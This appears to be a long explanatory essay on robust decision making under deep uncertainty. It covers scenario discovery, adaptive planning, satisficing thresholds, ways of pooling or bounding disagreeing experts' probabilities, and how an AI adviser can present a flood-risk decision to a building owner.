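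*Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank paper by Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014), describes robust decision making as agreeing on decisions instead of assumptions. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the parties settle the assumptions first, and the answer follows. One example is a $20 billion system to protect New Orleans from floods caused by the strongest hurricanes. At a discount rate of 3%, its benefits come to $6 billion if the chance of such a flood stays at 1 in 500 a year, but $23 billion if climate change and sinking land raise that chance fivefold over the century. Both assumptions are plausible, so supporters and opponents can each pick the one that suits them.

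In another example, four experts disagree about future rainfall and timber demand in a forested river catchment. Analysts score three plans under each expert's scenario, without asking for a compromise forecast. One plan is the best under one scenario but falls five points short of the best plan under another. The other two plans are never more than one point short of the best plan under any scenario. The experts can therefore reject the first plan while still disagreeing about rainfall.

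With three plans and four beliefs, minimax regret would serve the same purpose. Robust decision making is meant for problems with thousands of possible futures, where people can still change the plans.

### From framing to revision

The parties first frame the problem by listing the uncertainties, the actions they can take (the levers), the relationships that connect levers to results, and the measures they will use to judge success. For the owner in the flood example, the uncertainties might include rainfall, the state of the drains and the strength of the wall. The levers are the four options and anything else the owner could do. The relationships are a model of how water reaches the building. The owner could measure repair costs, safety and weeks out of the building separately, instead of combining them into one utility.

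A computer then runs each plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, where a future is one combination of values for all the uncertainties. Kalra and colleagues describe how the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California, tested its long-term plan in 200 futures. Climate models for the region differed even on whether winters would become wetter or drier. In 120 of the futures, the plan cost more than the agency could accept.

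*Scenario discovery* is the search for what the failures have in common. One widely used algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly trims a thin slice off the range of one uncertainty, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest proportion of failures among the runs that remain. The result is a description such as "rainfall down by at least a tenth and imports down by at least a fifth". A good description covers most of the failures and few of the successes, and is short enough to discuss in a meeting. These aims conflict, so the analyst has to balance them. Scenario discovery derives its scenarios from the plan's failures, whereas in traditional scenario planning people write two or three stories about the future and then plan for them.

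The water agency's plan was vulnerable when the climate was drier, imported water was harder to get and less water soaked into the ground. The agency proposed eight additions, including recycling storm water and storing the surplus from wet years. All of them reduced costs and vulnerability, but some were harder to carry out than others, and the analysts charted that trade-off. The agency chose to make its plan flexible and to start early on recycling and storage. This cut the number of high-cost futures from 120 to 25. The agency still had to judge whether those 25 were likely enough to justify spending more.

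The method is not yet common. *Lost in Projection*, a 2026 review of climate risk assessments, found robustness or adaptive planning in only two of them (8.3%). One obstacle is the effort needed to build the simulation models. Some researchers are now trying generative AI for this task, as in *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026).

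### Plans that change course

Planners often make a plan more robust by making it *adaptive*. An adaptive plan sets out what to do now, what *signpost* to watch for, and what to do if it appears. To choose signposts, planners list the assumptions the plan needs to succeed and ask which could fail during its lifetime. The owner might raise the ground floor now and leave room for a wall, then build the wall if the council stopped clearing the drains or the river passed a marked level twice in five years.

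London's sea defences work in a similar way. The Thames estuary's floodplain holds 1.25 million people and about £200 billion of property. Planners assembled several packages of river walls, barriers and flood storage, each suited to a different rise in sea level. They review the strategy every five to ten years, and can bring the next decision forward if the sea rises faster than they predicted. Methods other than robust decision making can also produce adaptive plans. Kalra and colleagues class this one as real options analysis, which needs agreed probabilities to put a value on keeping choices open.

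They also depend on a warning that comes early enough. Sea level rises slowly, but the first clear sign that the owner needs a wall could be a flooded building. A safety margin may work better where waiting is risky and later changes are expensive. In 2008, water managers in Copenhagen designed drains for 70% more runoff than they had then, because extra capacity costs little at the design stage but is expensive to add later.

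### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

The standard demonstration of the method is a study by Robalino and Lempert (2000). It is the main example in *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical assessment of the method, and Lempert still uses it in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025).

Robalino and Lempert asked whether a government that taxes carbon should also subsidise clean technology. A subsidy is most useful if something slows the spread of good technology, for example if every firm waits for others to try it first. They compared four strategies: no action, a tax, a subsidy, and both together. The tax and the subsidy were adaptive. The tax rose each year, within limits set by estimates of the damage from carbon, and dropped back to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy ended when the technology reached a set market share, or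 if it failed to reach a minimum share after a set number of years.

In Robalino and Lempert's model, simulated producers choose between energy technologies and learn from one another's experience. The model had thirty uncertain inputs, and the researchers kept only combinations of values that reproduced the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use. They then used a search algorithm to pick as varied a set as possible. This gave them 1,611 futures, whose mid-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten.

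They then calculated each strategy's regret in each future, measured in lost world output. The tax alone and the combination consistently did better than the other two strategies. The tax alone was best when climate damage was low and new technology spread easily, and the combination was best otherwise. The combination did almost as well as the tax alone in the futures that favored the tax, but the tax alone often did much worse than the combination in the rest.

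Their final chart has a probability on each axis, one for high climate damage and one for obstacles to the spread of technology. A boundary separates the beliefs that favour the tax from those that favour the combination, and the combination's region is larger. Readers can find their own beliefs on the chart and see which strategy those beliefs favour. The same kind of chart for the flood owner needs only one axis, with *switch points* (probabilities at which the best option changes) at 20%, 40% and 80%.

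Finally, Robalino and Lempert searched again, this time varying the uncertainties they had held fixed, and found no futures that would overturn their conclusion. But every future came from the same model, so the search could not have exposed a mistake in the model itself. The study also made the strong assumption that later governments would follow the rules for adjusting the tax.

### Good enough under every belief

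Robust decision making often involves what the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*, which means accepting an option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes a robust version, in which people look for the option that gives a good-enough outcome under the widest set of circumstances.

For an owner with a set of beliefs, an option passes if its expected utility reaches a threshold under every belief in the set. With a threshold of 60, the raised floor passes (85 if A is right, 65 if B is), and so does the wall (70 either way). Doing nothing scores only 50 if B is right, and the pump scores only 52.5 if A is right, so both fail.

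If no option passes under every belief, the owner can look for the one that passes under the most. The table shows the share of flood probabilities between 10% and 50% at which each option reaches the threshold.

| Threshold | Do nothing | Raise the ground floor | Build a wall | Install a pump system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 | 75% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| 68 | 55% | 85% | 100% | 0% |
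| 75 | 37.5% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 85 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An owner who sets the threshold at 68 should build the wall, one who sets it at 75 should raise the floor, and one who sets it at 85 should do nothing. As the threshold rises to 70, the options with the worst results under B's belief fail first, and the last one to pass is the option that maximin expected utility selects. Above 70, no option passes in every case, and an owner who insists on a very good result has to rely on A being right.

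A low threshold can let in a poor option. With a threshold of 51, the pump passes even though the wall is better on both beliefs. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating the threshold as necessary but not sufficient, so that the owner can still remove any option that another dominates.

They also see an advantage in counting the beliefs under which each option is acceptable, since maximin expected utility and the rule that mixes the best and worst cases consider only the most extreme beliefs. Suppose two tax policies do equally well when markets work perfectly and equally badly when they fail completely, but one does much better in between. Most people would want that policy, and counting beliefs favors it.

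### Choosing a fisheries policy with scenarios or forecasts

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) tested whether people choose differently when they see scenarios instead of probabilities. Participants had to recommend a fishery management policy that balanced economic and environmental aims. *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (Maven's Notebook, 2023), a report on a talk by co-author Andrew Parker, gives more detail about the design. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a computer display built around either scenarios or forecasts, and only the forecasts included likelihoods. Of the 79 possible combinations of policies, 18 had a relatively high expected value, and the researchers had designed five of those 18 to do well across a wide range of futures.

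The two groups explored the options in similar ways and were equally good at finding policies with a high expected value. But the scenario group chose robust policies significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures. People in the forecast group were more likely to agree that they had pictured a single future and planned for it.

The experiment is good evidence that the display affects the choice, but weaker evidence that scenarios improve decisions. This is because the researchers decided in advance which policies counted as robust, and a policy that does well in bad futures is better only if those futures are worth planning for. Parker warned that a vivid scenario can seem more likely than it is, and that a set of scenarios can all seem equally likely when they are not.

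The original project description, the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions' *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, proposed a harder test, whose main measure was whether people would discover a successful adaptive policy missing from their initial list. The published comparison covers which policies people chose, so it is less relevant to the claim that the method helps people invent better plans.

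### Emissions cuts tested on 100 models

In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (July 2026), Rennels, Errickson and colleagues applied the approach to how fast the world should cut emissions. They built 100 models by combining five projections of population and economic growth, two climate models, two assumptions about when large-scale carbon removal becomes possible, and five estimates of the damage from warming. They worked out the best path of emissions cuts for each model, then tested every path in all 100 models.

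The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches full decarbonisation by 2050. Its peak warming averages 2.2°C and ranges from 1.8°C to 2.6°C depending on the model, compared with 1.8°C to 5°C across all the paths. A path chosen by treating the 100 models as equally likely reaches full decarbonisation nearly thirty years later.

According to Rennels and colleagues, the cuts are faster because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. An excess of about 500 billion tons causes roughly four times as much regret, on average, as an equal shortfall, and about fifteen times as much in the worst cases. The largest regrets come from models in which warming does lasting harm to economic growth, so the result depends heavily on including that kind of damage estimate.

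However, part of the gap of almost thirty years may come from the list of paths rather than from avoiding regret. Rennels and colleagues also picked the path with the lowest *average* regret, and it too reaches full decarbonisation in 2050. With equal weights on the models, this path also has the highest average welfare, because the best achievable welfare in each model doesn't depend on which path is being tested. Two searches with the same goal therefore gave dates almost thirty years apart, but one was limited to the 100 existing paths and the other could construct a new one.

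The paths also don't change as people learn more, so the study leaves out the adaptive plans that are central to robust decision making. A real government could speed up or slow down as evidence about the damage came in.

### Hidden probabilities

The number of futures in which an option is acceptable depends on which futures the analyst includes. Suppose the assistant tests the owner's options in 100 futures, 30 of them with a flood, and calls a utility of 60 acceptable. Doing nothing is acceptable in 70 futures and the pump in 30. If 70 of the futures had a flood, the two numbers would be reversed. Counting futures therefore doesn't avoid probabilities, because whoever chooses the futures in effect decides how likely a flood is. Only the wall's count stays the same, since the wall is acceptable in all 100 futures either way.

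Counting beliefs, as in the threshold table, has a similar problem, because the table gives every percentage point between 10% and 50% the same weight. Mogensen and Thorstad recall Savage's objection that if such weights are probabilities, they average out to a single probability. Here that is 30%, so the owner could just maximise expected utility.

Mogensen and Thorstad tentatively reply that the weights are probabilities only if exactly one belief in the set is correct. Some philosophers hold that thin evidence supports no exact probability. On this view, the right response to such evidence is the whole range, and the beliefs inside it are not rival candidates for the truth. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people the reply will persuade, since planners often call the probabilities "unknown", as if there were a correct one to find. They also admit that the reply does not help with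 counting futures, because exactly one future will happen. It doesn't help the owner much either, since A and B are offering rival answers to the same question.

A more practical reply is to stop choosing plans by the count. Robalino and Lempert's chart shows which beliefs favour each strategy and leaves readers to find their own beliefs on it. Kalra and colleagues suggest that decision makers ask whether the conditions in which a plan fails are likely enough to justify a different plan. Decision makers then use probabilities openly, and only for the few conditions that could change their choice. But analysts still have to choose the range of each uncertainty, and they can't discover a failure in a future they never simulated.

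### Who sets the threshold

Choosing the threshold is a value judgement, and the owner's best option depends on it. Planners can reply that this judgement is the owner's to make, just as the utilities are the owner's to set. Often a threshold already exists, such as a legal safety standard or a lender's conditions.

Analysts can also check whether judging strategies by a different standard would change the conclusion. *Reopening California*, a study of when to lift COVID-19 restrictions, judged each strategy by the 75th percentile of its regret across many futures. Using the 100th percentile would have been equivalent to minimax regret. Changing the percentile could alter the ranking, but strategies that kept the same level of caution throughout remained dominated.

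Having a threshold at all is harder to explain, since the owner could instead count the beliefs under which each option is best. Mogensen and Thorstad answer by comparing beliefs to voters in an election. Suppose 60% of the voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split 30–30, and the tax wins. Under *approval voting*, people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so supporters of the combined policy can vote for both versions. Satisficing works similarly because each belief can count in favor of every option that meets the threshold. Avoiding vote splitting matters in planning because analysts can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

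The argument only works if the threshold stays fixed when the options change, but robust decision making often uses a regret threshold, which changes with them. If the owner accepts up to 10 points of regret, only the raised floor passes. Once the insurer offers its policy, the floor's largest regret rises to 22.5 and no option passes. With a fixed threshold of 60, the floor and the wall pass whether or not the policy is available. The method's developers defend using regret by arguing that decision makers don't want to look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to consistent advice, and add that an outcome can be catastrophic even if no option could have prevented it.

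They concede that approval voting, though better than counting first choices, may not be the best voting method, and that some methods need no threshold. One such method is to have every voter score every candidate and add up the scores. If A and B are the voters and expected utilities are the scores, the winner is the option that the equal-weight linear pool recommends.

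## Where the approaches part: weights, conflicting reasons and learning

Averaging A's and B's figures and minimising the largest regret both lead the owner to raise the ground floor. The two approaches differ much more when the experts are unevenly split. Suppose nineteen of the twenty experts the assistant consults put the chance of a flood at 10% and one puts it at 90%.

The equal-weight linear pool is 14%, so doing nothing is best, with an expected utility of 86 against 83 for raising the floor and 70 for the wall. An adviser who treats every figure from 10% to 90% as possible recommends the wall instead, because doing nothing has an expected utility of only 10 if the lone expert is right. The wall also has the smallest maximum regret, at 20, compared with 27.5 for raising the floor and 62.5 for doing nothing.

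### Weights or an admission test

A set of beliefs shows which figures the experts give but not how many give each one. The table shows what happens as more of the twenty experts move from 10% to 90%.

| Experts who say 90% | Linear pool | Best option under the pool | Maximin expected utility and minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 1–2 | 14–18% | Do nothing | Build a wall |
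| 3–7 | 22–38% | Raise the ground floor | Build a wall |
| 8–17 | 42–78% | Build a wall | Build a wall |
| 18–19 | 82–86% | Install a pump system | Build a wall |
| 20 | 90% | Install a pump system | Install a pump system |

Under the robust rules, the first dissenter changes the advice and the next eighteen make no difference. That is hard to defend if the experts are competent and have worked separately, because nineteen independent judgements are then much better evidence than one.

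But a headcount can also mislead. If the nineteen all took their figure from the same flood map, there are only two sources, and weighting them equally gives 50%, which favours the wall. The minority may also know more. Elkin and Pettigrew describe an intelligence organisation whose head reads every report, while each officer reads only a few, and they see no problem with adopting the head's opinion and ignoring the officers'. Similarly, if nineteen experts only looked up the district's base rate of 10%, while the twentieth looked it up and also inspected the building, the best estimate is the twentieth's 90%.

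Pooling therefore needs weights, and an assistant may have little basis for choosing them. But the weights rarely need to be exact. In the twenty-expert case, doing nothing stays best until the dissenter's weight passes 12.5%, which is two and a half times an equal share. With A and B, raising the floor is best for any weight on B between 25% and 75%.

A robust rule needs only a test of whose belief to include. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) summarises one such test, which the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982. Each belief gets a reliability score, and the adviser applies maximin expected utility to the beliefs that score high enough. This yes-or-no judgement looks easier to make than a numerical one, but it has a much larger effect on the decision. The owner builds a wall if the dissenter just reaches the required score, but does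 nothing if the dissenter falls just short. Confidence-based choice makes this change less abrupt, but it needs finer judgements about confidence, which are about as hard to justify as weights.

The test also has to be fair to dissenters. David Christensen argues that people should explain a disagreement without relying on their own reasoning about the disputed question. On this view, an assistant can't exclude the twentieth expert just for saying 90%. Jennifer Lackey objects that nobody has to take seriously a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4. But an estimate of 90% for a building near a river isn't absurd in that way, so the assistant would need another reason to exclude the expert, such as a bad record or a financial interest in selling walls.

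A record can also help set the weights. Suppose the twenty experts gave the same figures for a neighbour's building, and it then flooded. Multiplying each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the flood, and rescaling, raises the dissenter's weight from 5% to 32%. The pool for the owner's building becomes 36%, which favours raising the floor. After a second such flood it would be 75%, which favours the wall. If the neighbour's building had stayed dry, the dissenter's weight would have fallen below 1%. Elkin and Pettigrew defend this kind of adjustment, and a theorem they credit to Howard Raiffa shows that updating a linear pool makes it automatically. The calculation assumes that the two buildings are separate tests, so if one storm flooded both, it would count that storm twice.

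The range from 10% to 90% would stay the same in all of these cases, unless the adviser also used the record to decide whom to admit. So when one expert dissents from many, an admission test is easier to apply than weights but harder to justify. It is more defensible when there are only two or three rival models and none has a record. If the owner were choosing only between building the wall and doing nothing, building it would leave them 20 points worse off if the majority were right and 60 points better off if the dissenter were. The wall would therefore be worth building only if the dissenter had more than a 25% chance of being right, and the assistant can ask whether anything supports a probability that high.

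### Agreement for opposite reasons

Linear pooling and belief dominance both assume that if every expert's belief favours one option over another, the adviser should favour it too. Economists call the corresponding rule for groups the *Pareto principle*: if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that the Pareto principle is too broad. In his example, a poor country is deciding whether to accept a bridge to a richer neighbour, which an international organisation would pay for. Some of its people expect the bridge to sweep away their traditional way of life, and want this. The others love the traditions and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but they disagree about both what it will do and what would be good. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity* and argues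 that it gives the organisation no reason for or against building.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give the example of a duel between two men in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Each man assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing. If each is 85% sure he will win, each expects a utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 and prefers to fight. But one will win and the other will lose, so their average utility will be −2 whoever wins. They agree to fight only because their beliefs contradict each other.

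As a remedy, they propose a *restricted Pareto condition*: if everyone is indifferent between two options, and agrees on the probability of each outcome under both, society should be indifferent too. They prove that, when everyone involved maximises expected utility, society satisfies this condition exactly when its utilities and probabilities are weighted sums of the individuals' utilities and probabilities, respectively. So a principle about unanimous preferences supports the linear pool. However, the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it doesn't help with the twenty experts.

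In all these cases, people differ in their tastes as well as their beliefs. The flood owner's utilities are fixed, so A and B cannot agree in this spurious way if they supply only probabilities. They could if the assistant asked them for recommendations. One might recommend the wall because a flood is likely, and the other might think a flood unlikely but like walls for the privacy. Gilboa and colleagues mention that Raiffa raised a similar problem in 1968. Experts who supply both utilities and probabilities may all prefer one option, even though another has a higher expected utility when calculated from their average utilities and average probabilities. Raiffa would have followed the averages.

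The difficulty remains when each party holds a set of beliefs. *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a country that could protect its fish stocks against a rise in sea temperature of 3 degrees or more. The protection would reduce the catch if the rise were smaller. The technology industry expects a rise of only 2 degrees but supports the protection because it would profit from building it. The fishing industry supports it because it expects a rise of at least 4 degrees. If both industries instead accepted the same range, from 2 to 4 degrees, and judged options by their worst case, both would still want the protection. But the fishing industry would want it only as a hedge, and would stop supporting it if a neighbouring country promised to share its safer waters.

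Danan and colleagues therefore tried a stricter condition, where society has to follow the group only if an option is better for every person under every belief that person holds. Society's set of beliefs then has to lie where the individual sets overlap. A's 10% and B's 50% don't overlap, so an adviser following this rule would have to ignore one of them. A weaker version applies only to outcomes on which everyone has the same tastes. It allows any set of beliefs between 10% and 50%, including a single figure such as 30%, so it favours neither pooling the beliefs nor keeping them separate.

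*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) extends this work to people who withhold judgement. It considers the principle that if nobody is confident that one option is at least as good as another, society should not be confident of it either. This principle can fail even when everyone holds the same set of beliefs. In the paper's example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, both put the probability of a certain state between 20% and 80%. A reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob in that state, and the reverse otherwise, while the status quo is worth 0 to both. Neither is confident that the status quo is at least as good, since the reform's expected value is 10 for Ann if the probability is 80%, and 10 for Bob if it is 20%. Yet their average utility from the reform is −20 in either state, so the status quo is clearly better for the pair.

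When the principle covers only outcomes on which people's tastes agree, it implies that whichever belief is picked from each person's set, society's set must contain some weighted average of those beliefs. If A had said 5% to 15% and B 40% to 60%, the adviser's set would need at least one figure from 15% to 40%. A single figure of 30% would pass, and so would B's whole range, but a range of 50% to 60% would not.

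### Agreement that hides evidence

Experts with the same values can still agree on the wrong option. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, call this *complementary ignorance*. Someone draws a card from a deck with one joker. Alice learns privately that the card is not from a black suit, and Bob learns privately that it is not from a red one. Each gives the joker a probability of about 4%, so both would rather bet against it. But their combined information implies that the card is the joker. Linear pooling also gives about 4%. The restricted Pareto condition also favours betting against the joker, because Alice and Bob agree on the only probability that matters. Mongin and Pivato show that Danan and colleagues' weaker condition fails in the same way.

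The flood experts may be in this position. If only 2% of buildings in the district flood and the experts' evidence is independent, the multiplicative pool gives about an 84% chance of flooding. The pump system is then the best option, although both experts rank it below the wall.

If an assistant had dropped the pump because it was belief-dominated, the owner would be only about one point worse off, since the pump is worth 71 and the wall 70. The pump is the better choice only if the base rate is below about 2.7%.

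A larger mistake is possible when the experts agree completely. Suppose A and B had both said 18%. Both would then choose to do nothing, and the linear pool, the geometric pool and every robust rule would lead to the same choice, because the set of beliefs would contain only one figure. But if the base rate is 2% and the experts' evidence is independent, the combined probability is 70%. At that probability, doing nothing is worth 30 and the wall is worth 70. The important difference here is therefore between methods that use only the experts' final probabilities and methods that also use the reasons behind them.

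Those who trust unanimity can reply that the 84% depends on strong assumptions. If B had already seen A's gauge records, B's 50% would include all the evidence, and the wall would be best. An assistant also can't assume that two experts have independent evidence just because they work for different firms. But a combined probability may reasonably lie outside the experts' range even without separate evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew cite Christensen's example of a doctor who is 97% sure of a dose and learns that an equally good colleague is 96% sure of it. The doctor should probably become more than 97% sure.

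Mongin's paper suggests a way to settle particular cases. An urn holds many black balls and a few white ones, say 5%. Two people each draw a ball in private, put it back, and say how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even. Someone who has drawn a white ball answers 5%, because the number is even only if the other person's ball was also white. If both answer 5%, an observer can work out that both drew white and that the number is certainly even. If the two hear each other's answers, they can work this out too and will change their minds. So the assistant could show A and B each other's evidence and ask again. If both still say 18%, their agreement is good evidence for 18%. If both move towards 70%, they first agreed only because neither had seen the other's evidence.

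Often the assistant has only published reports and can't question the experts. It can then calculate the combined probability and add it to the set of beliefs. The set now runs from 10% to 84%, so the pump is no longer belief-dominated, and the minimax-regret advice changes from raising the floor to building the wall.

Pivato and Tchouante (2024) argue in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that one theorem should not settle both what a group should believe, which is a question about evidence, and how it should weigh its members' interests, which is a question of ethics. They derive the weighted sum of utilities from choices that depend only on events whose probabilities people with very different beliefs nearly agree on, such as a late digit in a precise measurement. Their result does not restrict how to combine beliefs. For an adviser with a single client, this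 weakens the Pareto argument for the linear pool.

### Refusing free information

Someone who follows maximin expected utility may prefer not to hear free information. Suppose the owner knows from good records that the chance of a flood is exactly 30%, so raising the floor is best, with an expected utility of 75. A surveyor offers to inspect the building for free and call it "wet" or "dry". The verdict is right with an unknown probability between 30% and 70%, which is the same whether or not a flood is coming.

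If the surveyor is right 70% of the time, the probability of a flood and a "wet" verdict is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The probability of no flood and a "wet" verdict is also 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3), so the chance of a flood after "wet" is 50%. If the surveyor is right only 30% of the time, that chance is 0.09 ÷ 0.58, or 16%. After a "dry" verdict, the chance of a flood is 16% if the surveyor is right 70% of the time and 50% if the surveyor is right 30% of the time. Either verdict therefore widens an exact 30% into a range from 16% to 50%, which is called *dilation*.

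After either verdict, the owner's lowest expected utility is 65 for raising the floor and 70 for the wall, so maximin expected utility favours the wall. An owner who thinks ahead would turn the surveyor away, because hearing the verdict leads them to choose the wall, which is worth 70, when they would otherwise raise the floor, which is worth 75.

An owner with a single belief never expects to lose by hearing free information, since they can always ignore it. Minimax regret also avoids the problem in this example, because it favours raising the floor both before and after the verdict. Maximin has the problem even if the surveyor is never worse than a coin toss. If the verdict is right with a probability between 50% and 70%, the maximin owner will build the wall after "wet" and raise the floor after "dry". This plan is worth 72.5 in the worst case, less than 75.

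Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use such cases to argue that Ellsberg's choices are mistakes. Their example is his three-colour urn, which in the version given earlier holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Someone using maximin expected utility prefers the $100 bet on "black or yellow", worth at least $67, to the bet on "red or yellow", worth at least $33. Now suppose this person will learn whether the ball is yellow and, if it is not, can then choose between red and black. After "not yellow", the probability of red, previously exactly one third, could be anything from one third to one, and black might be impossible. They would choose red and so end up with "red or yellow". They should therefore be willing to pay up to $33 not to be told.

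Every known way of avoiding this has a drawback. Someone who does not think ahead can lose money for certain. In the surveyor example, an owner might pay a non-refundable deposit for raising the floor, hear the verdict, and then build the wall instead. Building the wall without paying the deposit would have left them better off in every state.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff take another approach, which is to discard any beliefs that would change the original plan. After hearing the verdict, the owner would ignore all probabilities above 40% only because they had planned to raise the floor. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts. In one of their examples, the same news leaves a person with different ranges of belief depending on an investment that no longer affects the choice.

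In 2003 the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed that the initial set of beliefs should contain every combination of a plausible probability for each verdict with a plausible probability of a flood after that verdict. In the example, the owner's initial range would then be 16% to 50%. The owner would build the wall with or without the survey and would have no reason to avoid the survey. But they would have to give up the 30% figure that the records support, only because a survey might take place.

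In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies to Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the refusal reflects a trade-off that arises naturally under ambiguity. Information is valuable, but so is being able to commit to a plan, and hearing the information can make a commitment harder to keep. The surveyor example fits this explanation, because listening would do no harm if the owner could commit to raising the floor whatever the verdict.

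Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated this kind of reply. They accept that a smoker may reasonably throw away cigarettes to resist a later urge. But a way of representing uncertainty is not an urge, and people can change it if they find that it makes them avoid evidence. They suspect that people avoid unknown odds out of a habit that makes sense when an opponent may have rigged the odds. An owner may need that habit when a seller of flood walls quotes a figure, but it is less useful with an honest surveyor.

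The objection is serious for maximin expected utility as a general rule, but weaker against the other robust methods. Al-Najjar and Weinstein do not extend their critique to minimax regret or to incomplete preferences like Bewley's, on which belief dominance is based.

### Two bets in a row

Elga's argument is aimed at nearly all rules that use a range of probabilities. Someone offers a pair of bets, one immediately after the other, and announces both in advance. With stakes adjusted to suit the flood owner's range of 10% to 50%, the bets could be:

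| | If it floods | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | Lose $20 | Win $15 |
| Second bet | Win $25 | Lose $10 |
| Both together | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Anyone with a single probability will accept at least one of the bets, because the first is attractive below 43% and the second above 29%. But at 50% the first has an expected loss of $2.50, and at 10% the second has an expected loss of $6.50. An owner who uses maximin expected utility and judges each bet alone will therefore refuse both, giving up the certain $5 from taking them together. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities. That conclusion allows different people to have different probabilities, so A and B could both be reasonable.

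Some rules avoid the loss by acting as if the range were a single number. For a choice between two options, minimax regret gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range. At 30%, both bets are worth taking. Elga thinks such a rule defeats the purpose of having a range. Someone whose range is 10% to 80% would have to value a ticket that pays $100 at exactly $45, even though their evidence was supposed to be too vague for an exact figure.

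Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply to Elga that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that his argument relies on overly strong principles of rationality. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga has not proved his case.

The flood owner can avoid the loss and still use maximin expected utility by thinking ahead and counting the bets they already hold. Once they have taken the first bet, they will take the second too, because the two together guarantee $5. They will refuse the second bet and gain nothing if they have refused the first. An owner who foresees this takes the first bet. The loss therefore comes from judging each bet in isolation, not from the range itself.

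Looking ahead saves the owner from losing the $5, but it also makes them turn the surveyor away. Neither problem can arise if the owner has only one decision to make and no more information is coming. If the owner is also deciding about insurance, or expects a survey next month, a cautious adviser should compare whole plans, including what to do after each possible verdict. An owner who can't be relied on to keep to such a plan has a reason to prefer a single pooled probability.

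## What an AI adviser should say and when it should choose

An assistant that has consulted A and B may have one of three jobs. The owner may only want to know how likely a flood is, may want help deciding what to do about it, or may have told the assistant to deal with the problem within a budget, which leaves the choice to the assistant.

A single pooled estimate is suitable when the owner asks for a probability. An owner who asks how likely a flood is may need one number for an insurance calculation, and "10% or 50%" is of little use for that. The assistant has also probably read more of the evidence than the owner, so it can weigh the two experts better. It should still mention their figures, as in "about 30%, though one expert says 10% and another 50%", so the owner can see how easily the estimate could change.

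When the owner will decide, a range and a short list of the remaining options are usually more useful. The owner may know things the assistant doesn't, for example that they plan to sell in two years or that building work would drive out a tenant. The choice also depends on how cautious the owner wants to be, which the assistant can't learn from studies of the river.

The case for a robust choice is strongest when an agent acts on delegated authority and has to pick one option. The owner can't correct the agent's reasoning before it takes effect, and a wall is hard to undo. The owner can also hold the agent to a limit, such as never choosing an option more than five points worse than the best one on either expert's figures. The case is weaker for agents that make many similar decisions. If an agent looked after a thousand such buildings on different rivers and 300 of them flooded, raising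 every floor would give an average utility of 75, and building a wall around every building would give 70.

The jobs can overlap. An owner who asks "What would you do?" wants a recommendation, and the assistant should give one and explain it.

### A procedure for the flood owner

The procedure below is a synthesis of the methods described so far. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

The assistant first checks that A and B are answering the same question. One might count water in the basement as a flood, while the other counts only water above the ground floor. Suppose both mean water above the ground floor at some point in the next ten years.

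The assistant then tries to find out what evidence each expert used. It has to do this before comparing the options, because two experts with separate evidence can both say 18% when their combined evidence points to 70%. Suppose the assistant has only A's and B's published reports, which don't explain enough to show what evidence each expert used.

The assistant next checks whether the disagreement changes which option is best. If one option were best at both 10% and 50%, and so at every probability in between, the assistant could recommend it and mention the disagreement only briefly. Here, doing nothing is best at 10% and the wall is best at 50%, so the assistant has more to do. It drops the pump system, which is worse than the wall at both probabilities, but records why, since the pump would be best if new evidence raised the probability above 80%.

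The assistant now works out the switch points. For two options, where one gives more protection and costs more,

switch point = cost without a flood ÷ (cost without a flood + gain with a flood).

Compared with doing nothing, raising the floor scores 10 points lower without a flood and 40 points higher with one, so the switch point is 10 ÷ (10 + 40), or 20%. Compared with raising the floor, building the wall scores 20 points lower without a flood and 30 points higher with one, so that switch point is 20 ÷ (20 + 30), or 40%. The owner therefore only needs to know whether the probability of a flood is below 20%, between 20% and 40%, or above 40%. That is also an easier question to put to a third expert than asking for an exact probability.

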